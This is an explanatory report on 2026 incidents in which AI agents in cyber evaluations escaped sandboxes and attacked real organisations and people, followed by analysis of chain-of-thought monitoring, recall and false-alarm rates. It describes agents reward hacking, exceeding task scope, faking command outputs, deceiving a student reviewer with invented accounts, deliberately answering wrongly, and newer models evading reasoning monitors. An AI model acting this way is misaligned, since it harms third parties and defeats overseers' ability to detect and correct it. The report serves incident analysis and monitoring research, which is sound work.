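Many of the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six agents considered reporting the activity to a human, and none did.

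#### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' main motive. OpenAI maintains that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face's investigators reached much the same view, and early press coverage repeated it. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60, and solutions or records for around 30. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could seek another agent's transcript either to copy its answer or to learn how the scorer had graded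 it.

METR's account better fits what the agents believed by July 11. Many had decided that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a legitimate solution, and they already had a way to compute the flags. OpenAI's account better fits the start of the episode, when agents were asking one another for evaluation material hosted on Hugging Face. Under either account, the agents were reward hacking, and the attack was far outside the test's scope.

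#### Whether the records can be trusted

The two reports also differ on whether the agents corrupted the evidence. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents had faked the result of at least one command. The two may be describing different runs, because OpenAI was discussing the models' behaviour in training. The fakes METR saw were only small, obvious tests of the technique. It found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier part of its transcript, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

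The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. They wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and several seemed to assume that it would see their actions but not their thoughts. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

#### What the investigators could not examine

METR couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. Its analysis contained mistakes and often reflected the point of view of the agents it was examining. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

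The same article criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms of the investigation. OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts METR saw were from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded.

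In late July, METR proposed that outside investigators of such incidents establish which safeguards were active, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR got unusually good access to the agents' reasoning, but little else that it had asked for. As a result, almost everything we know about how OpenAI's staff handled the alerts comes from OpenAI.

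### Containment, monitoring and response

OpenAI's containment failed because the agents, though blocked from direct internet access, could reach a server that was able to reach the internet. Repairing one flaw in that server left others for them to find. With a stronger sandbox, the same agents might have spent the week cheating without harming anyone outside OpenAI, but the company had also trusted its sandbox before the incident.

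The lack of a reasoning monitor mattered most between July 7 and July 19. OpenAI's timeline lists no security alert in that period, although agents were sending tens of thousands of messages and breaking into another company. The clearest evidence was in the chains of thought, where agents discussed cheating, stolen credentials and the limits of their task. OpenAI claims its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

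Even so, an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had not acted on earlier warnings. The internal team saw unauthorised internet access in May, and the June responders found the message board while the evaluation was still running. In July, the company discovered that agents had taken over a server, but it restarted the tests within two days. OpenAI did not need a chain-of-thought monitor to act on any of these discoveries. Stopping the evaluation in June, or keeping it off in July until someone had worked out what the agents were doing, would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

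A monitor might have made those decisions easier. If responders had seen a passage in which an agent admitted it was going beyond its task, they would have found it harder to dismiss the activity as normal. This is a reason to expect better decisions from people who can see the reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee them.

A later incident suggests that faster detection isn't enough if the response is still slow. On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California's attorney general claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

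### Criticism of OpenAI's account

Some critics think the main failure was in OpenAI's alignment training, which the debate about monitoring overlooks. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a blog post from before OpenAI's technical report, thezvi argues that this training failed before the company's infrastructure and supervision did, and more seriously. On this view, a model fails as soon as it tries to attack a real target, whether or not anything stops it. METR's findings support this, since many agents recognised the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. But developers test unfinished models partly to discover such failings, so they can't rely on their models' good behaviour to keep the test safe.

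The post also says the test ran without any meaningful supervision. OpenAI's later report suggests this is slightly oversimplified, since there was some supervision and it produced several warnings. In some ways, this reflects worse on the company than if nobody had noticed anything.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Its report describes the agents' actions in much more detail than the company's own decisions. It doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June evaluation continue, whether anyone passed on what the internal team had seen in May, or who decided that the July repairs were sufficient.

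OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Yet according to its own timeline, all three were present in May, when agents with missing files began leaving notes for one another, and the message board was in use again in June. The combination may be rare across OpenAI's work, but by July 7 the company had good reason to expect it in this evaluation.

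California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, 2026. The state accuses the company of testing risky models in an unsafe environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safeguards, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

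## What happened in Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests?

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own cyber evaluations for similar behaviour. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, which made up three separate incidents. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents targeting real people in tests that were still running. Unlike OpenAI's models, none of these models had to exploit an unknown flaw to escape a sandbox, because they could already reach the internet.

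Because of the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude had internet access in environments where the prompts told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic says neither company knew about this until the review, and it hasn't explained which of them misunderstood what. Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July but doesn't appear to have published an account, so we have only Anthropic's.

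The models reached the internet in different ways. One had a direct connection from its own container, one found credentials in the test environment that let it get out, and one could go through the machines it was supposed to attack. If the companies had checked only whether the model's own container was cut off from the internet, they would probably have caught just one of the three.

### What the three models did

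Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the models, had to find the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real and reachable, and went on looking for the user's name there. It downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted an account, and it lost access only when the company's server stopped responding. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in three other runs. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

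Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers to approved partners, read in its test environment that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it.

When the model tried to register an account, it noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it then concluded that someone had staged the environment, because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities and the clocks read 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine.

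Mythos 5 needed an email address to register on PyPI and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to get money to pay for a number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

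The third model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the model's run, the target machine shut down because someone had configured it to run for only 24 hours. The model went looking for the target, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook some neighbouring machines for those of other competitors in the exercise, and broke into one company's application. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

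In July, Anthropic saw the model's decision to stop as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. Its later experiments make that decision look more like luck. When researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, too rarely for anyone to rely on.

### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

Anthropic first treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept describing the real internet as simulated. It retracted much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning (they read evidence in whatever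 way let them continue) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed each command output from its run, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs that way, about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so while its plan depended on the internet being fake.

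The researchers also restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI attack and edited what it saw. Adding realistic details raised the share of attempts in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of attempts with or without these details. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of attempts.

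Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It accepted that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. Adding a record that showed the company's website was years old made almost no difference, and the model still engaged the site in about two thirds of attempts. A banner saying access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and the remaining engagement was mostly harmless reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented this incident, which Anthropic judged the worst of the July incidents by impact.

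These experiments are limited because the researchers relied on AI models to grade most of the results, and because a restarted run carries over the bad behaviour that came before the restart. Anthropic also studied Mythos 5 with interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. It found weak signs that the model was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

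Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it found that one training decision probably made the behaviour worse. It had trained one version of the model on exercises that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and its employees preferred a version trained without them, which became Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

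Newer models behave better in simulations of these incidents. In a capture-the-flag task that could only be solved by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The improvement seems to have continued with Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than almost any other recent Claude model that it was in a test, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

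### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three to four months. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

The true delay was longer. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found the missed runs, which included a fourth incident from January 2026 that nobody had noticed for at least six months.

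The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and used a command to end it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. It eventually got onto the internet and broke into a third party's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, it almost always treated the machine as part of the exercise. Someone reading the transcript during the test could easily have decided to end the run, since the model was trying to stop.

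A working way to quit the task might also have prevented the research model's attack. When Anthropic replayed that run with a command for abandoning a broken task, the model used the command every time, within four turns of finding that its target was down.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, though the company's previous search had also seemed thorough, and the reasoning in a transcript can mislead an AI reviewer.

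### What a live monitor would have changed

Anthropic expects that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. It believes properly sealed environments would have prevented the attacks, but it doesn't claim that monitoring alone would have.

The runs left time to intervene, since each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 published a package about 1,300 actions after writing that doing so might be a real attack, so a person alerted when it wrote this would probably have had hours to respond. Opus 4.7 left much less time. It began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the company, so a monitor would probably have had to stop the run automatically to prevent that.

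Anthropic later tested several of its monitors on the transcripts. The live monitors it had built since the incidents, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging, but Anthropic designed these monitors with these cases in mind and doesn't give a detection rate.

An older system, which reads finished transcripts including the chain of thought, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It also caught the research model, but only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. It would probably have missed Mythos 5, since it flagged only about 1% of that model's actions. The monitor, too, had accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

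Anthropic believed the environments were sealed, so it would probably have given a monitor running at the time the same wrong information it gave Claude. The monitor would then have needed network records, or instructions to raise an alarm at any sign of internet access, to detect the error.

Anthropic's blocking classifiers would have stopped all three models within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The classifiers would have ended an honest run just as quickly.

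### Irregular's other clients and METR's review

Other developers have had this kind of problem too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to the outlet's summer reporting on "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. The article attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations rather than to a series of independent model failures. A shared vendor explains how one kind of mistake could affect several developers, but not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had recognised as real.

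By contrast, METR (2026), an outside tester, reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a fuller account.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. At OpenAI, METR had to work within a period of less than three weeks that the company chose. METR doesn't appear to have published any conclusions about Anthropic's incidents.

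Two other METR publications are separate from this hacking investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a document that Anthropic wrote in August and relied only on that document. The other is METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, which is separate according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So far, the detailed evidence about what Claude did and why comes from Anthropic, which trained it.

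### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into, and had switched off the developers' blocking classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and July 28, 2026.

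Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The other two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public OpenAI model that had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. We can't compare these rates directly with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI also counted lesser acts, such as an agent's appeal against the suspension of its GitHub account.

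#### The attack on an open-source project

Most of the activity came from one Mythos 5 agent. While researching its target online, it found a programmer whose email address used a domain the agent had already seen in its sandbox's network records. It wrongly concluded that infecting the programmer's software would give it control of the target. It then submitted malicious code to one of the programmer's projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code.

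Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the malware and publicly warned the project's maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how the agent argued with him, then used a second invented account to vouch for the code. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, excerpted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it would look independent.

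Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents and had begun to doubt his own judgement. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. The agent had also emailed the maintainer and another developer under false names, sometimes with malicious downloads. In a second project, it had hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

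#### What the agent wrote about its targets

The agent considered whether the situation was real. In a passage in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it decided that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". But it still seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise, much as Opus 4.7 had with the company it attacked. AISI can't say when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

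In Anthropic's experiment, a plain statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5's original attack. But TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian report from November, says that in AISI's later analysis the model attacked just as often when told explicitly that there was a real person on the other side. The results may differ because the two organisations used different wording or different runs. Evaluators therefore can't assume that telling Mythos 5 a target is real will stop it from attacking.

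As at OpenAI, agents often overstepped when they couldn't find a legitimate solution. AISI had mistakenly given some agents on the harder range the other range's prompt, which led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the wrong prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs with the correct prompt.

#### How AISI found out

Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning live. AISI had general security monitoring, but no system for watching the evaluation as it ran and no second model checking each action. On the morning of July 28, the security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. It then used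 automated tools and expert readers to search all 122 transcripts and establish the total of 19 actions.

Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, and thought that with the classifiers also off, attacks on real targets were to be expected. AISI largely accepts the point. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

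### Who read the reasoning, and when

The organisations made quite different decisions about internet access, but each had a record of the models' reasoning that nobody was reading at the time.

| Tests | Internet access | Was reasoning recorded? | Who read it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Blocked, but agents broke out through a package server | Yes | Investigators, after the attack |
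| Anthropic, from January 2026 | Open by mistake | Yes | Automated reviewers on a sample of finished runs, then a full search from July 23 |
| AISI, July 25–28, 2026 | Open by design | Yes | The evaluation team, within minutes of a traffic alert on July 28 |

AISI responded much faster than Anthropic because it had an alert to respond to. Anthropic's months of delay came from not looking.

AISI was also lucky to get an alert. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and the security team noticed the Tor traffic, not the attack. If GitHub had let the agent connect normally, its visits would have looked like permitted internet use, and AISI might instead have learned of the attack from Demir or the maintainer.

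## How much can a chain-of-thought monitor catch during a cyber evaluation?

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the July agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a passive monitor could have given staff time to prevent the attack without blocking any permitted exploits. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has tested it mainly against an incident it already understood.

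### The replay of the July attack

In October, OpenAI gave more detail about the check behind its claim, in which it replayed the recorded activity with its current monitors switched on. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8 and first executed a command on Hugging Face's servers at 17:24 on July 11, about 89 hours later. An alert 30 minutes after that escape would have come more than 88 hours before the breach. OpenAI may be counting from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of July 9, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and got past the network controls. If so, it would be useful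 to know whether the monitors missed the earlier access or OpenAI left it out of the replay.

A monitor would very probably have raised some alarm, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. One reasoned that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack. OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments on recorded July runs and found that its auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

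But nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not include checking the report's claims. Diario TI points out that the October replay is also OpenAI's own reconstruction, and that no independent validation of it has been published.

While reviewing past runs, OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor's *recall*, the share of real cases that a monitor catches, for the kinds of behaviour involved. It doesn't say whether the deployed monitors received the same improvements. If they did, the replay tested them on behaviour they had already been improved to catch. Either way, the claim is about the system OpenAI had in late August, so we don't know what its July monitors would have caught if someone had connected them to the evaluation.

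A replay of known misconduct can't measure false alarms either, because a monitor that paged staff about every run would have passed the same test. OpenAI's August accounts don't include a false-alarm rate. Its October post, the company's fullest description of the system, also covers simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Such audits could produce a false-alarm rate. False alarms are evidently still a problem, since they are why OpenAI lets only alerts from frontier training page a responder at any hour.

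A real escape in September is better evidence than the replay, because nobody could have tuned the monitors to it in advance. During a training run, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is only one case, and we can't tell how many others the monitors missed. It also seems to have happened during ordinary training, where an attempt to get around network controls stands out more than it would in a hacking test.

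A fairer test would mix bad runs with ordinary ones and use incidents that the monitor's developers hadn't studied. AISI's 122 runs from July would be a small but useful set, because AISI has searched all of them and knows which ten contain unsanctioned actions.

### What experiments have measured

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025), the research behind OpenAI's early GPT-4o monitor, compared two monitors of a frontier model during training on coding tasks. Both were GPT-4o with the same prompt. One read only the model's actions and final outputs, while the other also read its chain of thought.

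During training, the model discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. It could exit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them. The researchers could find both tricks afterwards with a simple text search, and they used the results to score the monitors.

| What the monitor saw | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
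|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed cheats from 40% to 5%. *Precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, fell slightly, but is hard to interpret. The monitors were looking for any misbehaviour, while the answer key covered only two tricks, so any other cheating they caught was counted as a false alarm. But both tricks had also become very common, which makes high precision much easier to achieve.

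The 95% figure also applies only to cheats the researchers already knew about. They rarely found one the monitor had missed, but they acknowledge there may be many they never found. A cyber evaluation has the same problem, and the unknown cases matter more because one could be an attack on a real company.

In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a weaker model on tasks where it could easily cheat by editing the tests. This time they gave the monitor, GPT-4o, only the model's reasoning. The monitor stayed the same, but its recall rose to nearly 100% during training because the model wrote more openly about cheating. A monitor's recall therefore depends on the model being monitored, so a developer can't measure it once and assume it will hold for the next model.

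OpenAI calls this property *monitorability*, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a suite of 13 evaluations to measure it. They used three designs:

- Some evaluations change the prompt and test whether a monitor can detect the effect on the model's reasoning. In one, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced cybersecurity knowledge. One model decided to give a wrong answer and wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."
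- Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can find evidence that the model used one of them.
- The rest use tasks where the outcome reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

Each monitor's score was the share of positive cases it flagged multiplied by the share of negative cases it didn't flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, reading only the chain of thought worked much better than reading only the actions and answers, and reading everything worked best. Most of the models tested were fairly monitorable, but none was perfectly monitorable.

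Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This is encouraging for cyber evaluations, because testers often let models reason at length to measure their full ability. But at OpenAI, agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the message board, so the runs that are easiest to monitor may also be the ones where monitoring is most needed.

Guan and colleagues also found that a weak monitor improved when it had more time to think, and improved faster if it could see the chain of thought. Developers can therefore catch more by spending more on monitoring. Monitoring also improved when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the model's reasoning about them. In a cyber evaluation, it would be best to ask these questions after the run, since a question in the middle could affect what the model does next.

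A monitor can work well even if the chain of thought leaves things out. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that doesn't write down 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor can still follow the work if it can supply that fact itself. Omissions matter only when they hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

The same publication corrects a result from the original suite. In tests of whether a model was deliberately underperforming, monitorability had seemed to fall late in one training run. But the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so the researchers were asking the monitor to explain wrong answers that were largely random. Monitorability is hard to measure when misconduct is rare, and a developer might be tempted in those same cases to conclude that there is no misconduct to find.

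These studies strongly support giving monitors the chain of thought as well as the actions. They don't provide a detection rate for cyber evaluations, because none of the 13 evaluations appears to be a hacking test that permits only some attacks.

### Astra's reduced monitorability

The results from 2025 may also be too optimistic for newer models. OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, that Astra's monitorability had declined. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI gave Astra more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether it could control its own chain of thought. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra changed it as instructed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

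This test measures what Astra can do when asked, and a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use this ability to hide something. But OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reduced or altered its reasoning when told that it was being monitored. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. In those cases, the monitor can check only the actions, without the reasoning that made such a difference in the 2025 experiment.

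OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but if those flags depended partly on reading its reasoning, some of the difference could also be because Astra is harder to monitor.

The trend continued in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He concludes that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters, but concedes that monitors can still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts if they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

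The evidence so far does not fully support his conclusion. In AISI's simulated cyber tasks, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning before going beyond them, which a chain-of-thought monitor should catch. But the trend is worrying, because OpenAI relies more on monitoring when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and its most capable models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI is investigating alternatives such as activation monitoring.

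The July replay can't settle this question because it used pre-Astra models that wrote openly about their plans. To know what a monitor would catch today, a developer has to test the monitor on the model it plans to evaluate, using the evaluation's reasoning settings.

### How a monitor judges scope

Misconduct is unusually hard to spot in a cyber evaluation, even when the reasoning is easy to read. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards among the things OpenAI's automated investigators look for, and a capture-the-flag task calls for some of the same behaviour.

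The monitor therefore has to judge scope, which usually depends on facts that aren't visible in the command itself:

| Action | In scope if | Out of scope if |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for open ports | The machines belong to the practice network | They belong to the developer or an outside organisation |
| Using a password | The model found it on the practice target | It belongs to a real user |
| Contacting a package server | The model needs software for its task | It is using the server to reach the internet or other agents |
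| Uploading a software package | The registry is part of the simulation | The registry is public |

ExploitGym was even harder to monitor because agents were allowed to use only one specified vulnerability. An agent could attack the right machine and retrieve the right flag but still break the rules by using a different vulnerability. To detect this, a monitor would have to understand the exploit well enough to tell which vulnerability it used.

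The chain of thought helps a monitor most when the model knows it is breaking a rule and writes this down. It can mislead the monitor when the model has convinced itself that the action is allowed. For instance, Anthropic's older monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once Anthropic removed the reasoning. Baker and colleagues found the reverse, but their model generally knew it was cheating, while Mythos 5 kept writing that its targets weren't real.

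An agent's reasoning can change quickly. During the July attack, an agent seeking to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

A monitor that read only the last message might classify the attack as authorised. To avoid this error, it would need the earlier hesitation and the information that another agent had no power to give permission. OpenAI's reviewing model receives the same context the agent had when it acted, so it could in principle make the same error. The investigating agent at the next stage can read the agent's full history, but only if the reviewer flags the run.

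A developer can reduce both kinds of error by showing the monitor two versions of each run, one with the reasoning and one without. If either version looks suspicious, the run goes to the next stage. This catches more of the cases where reasoning misleads the monitor, but it costs more and produces more false alarms.

Agents may also try to alter their records, so the developer should store the monitor's copy where they can't reach it.

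### False alarms across many runs

Guan and colleagues chose a score that doesn't change with how common misconduct is, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. But when misconduct is rare, most of the alerts people have to answer can be false alarms, even if the monitor is accurate.

Suppose a developer does 50,000 runs and the model goes out of scope in 50 of them. The monitor has 95% recall, the figure from the 2025 experiment, and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. The false-alarm rate and the number of runs are invented.

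The monitor catches about 48 of the 50 bad runs (0.95 × 50) and flags about 500 of the 49,950 good ones (0.01 × 49,950). Staff receive about 547 alerts, of which only 9% are true. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 137 hours. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the monitor catches the same number of bad runs, but staff receive only about 97 alerts. Roughly half of those are true, which makes them much easier to take seriously.

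The result depends heavily on how often models go out of scope. The table applies the same assumed error rates to the numbers from the 2026 incidents. METR reports only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the total of 50,000 in the last row is a guess.

| Runs | Out of scope | Alerts at 1% false alarms | Share true | Alerts at 0.1% false alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
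| Hypothetical: 50,000 | 50 | 547 | 9% | 97 | 49% |
| Anthropic: 141,006 | 6 | 1,416 | 0.4% | 147 | 4% |
| OpenAI, July: 50,000 assumed | 1,200 | 1,628 | 70% | 1,189 | 96% |

At OpenAI, misconduct had become so common by July 11 that even a mediocre monitor would have produced mostly true alerts. Staff also didn't need to catch every agent, because investigating a few would have led them to the message board. Anthropic's incidents would have been harder to catch because the six bad runs were spread over several months. Staff would have had to find each one among hundreds of false alarms, or dozens with the better monitor.

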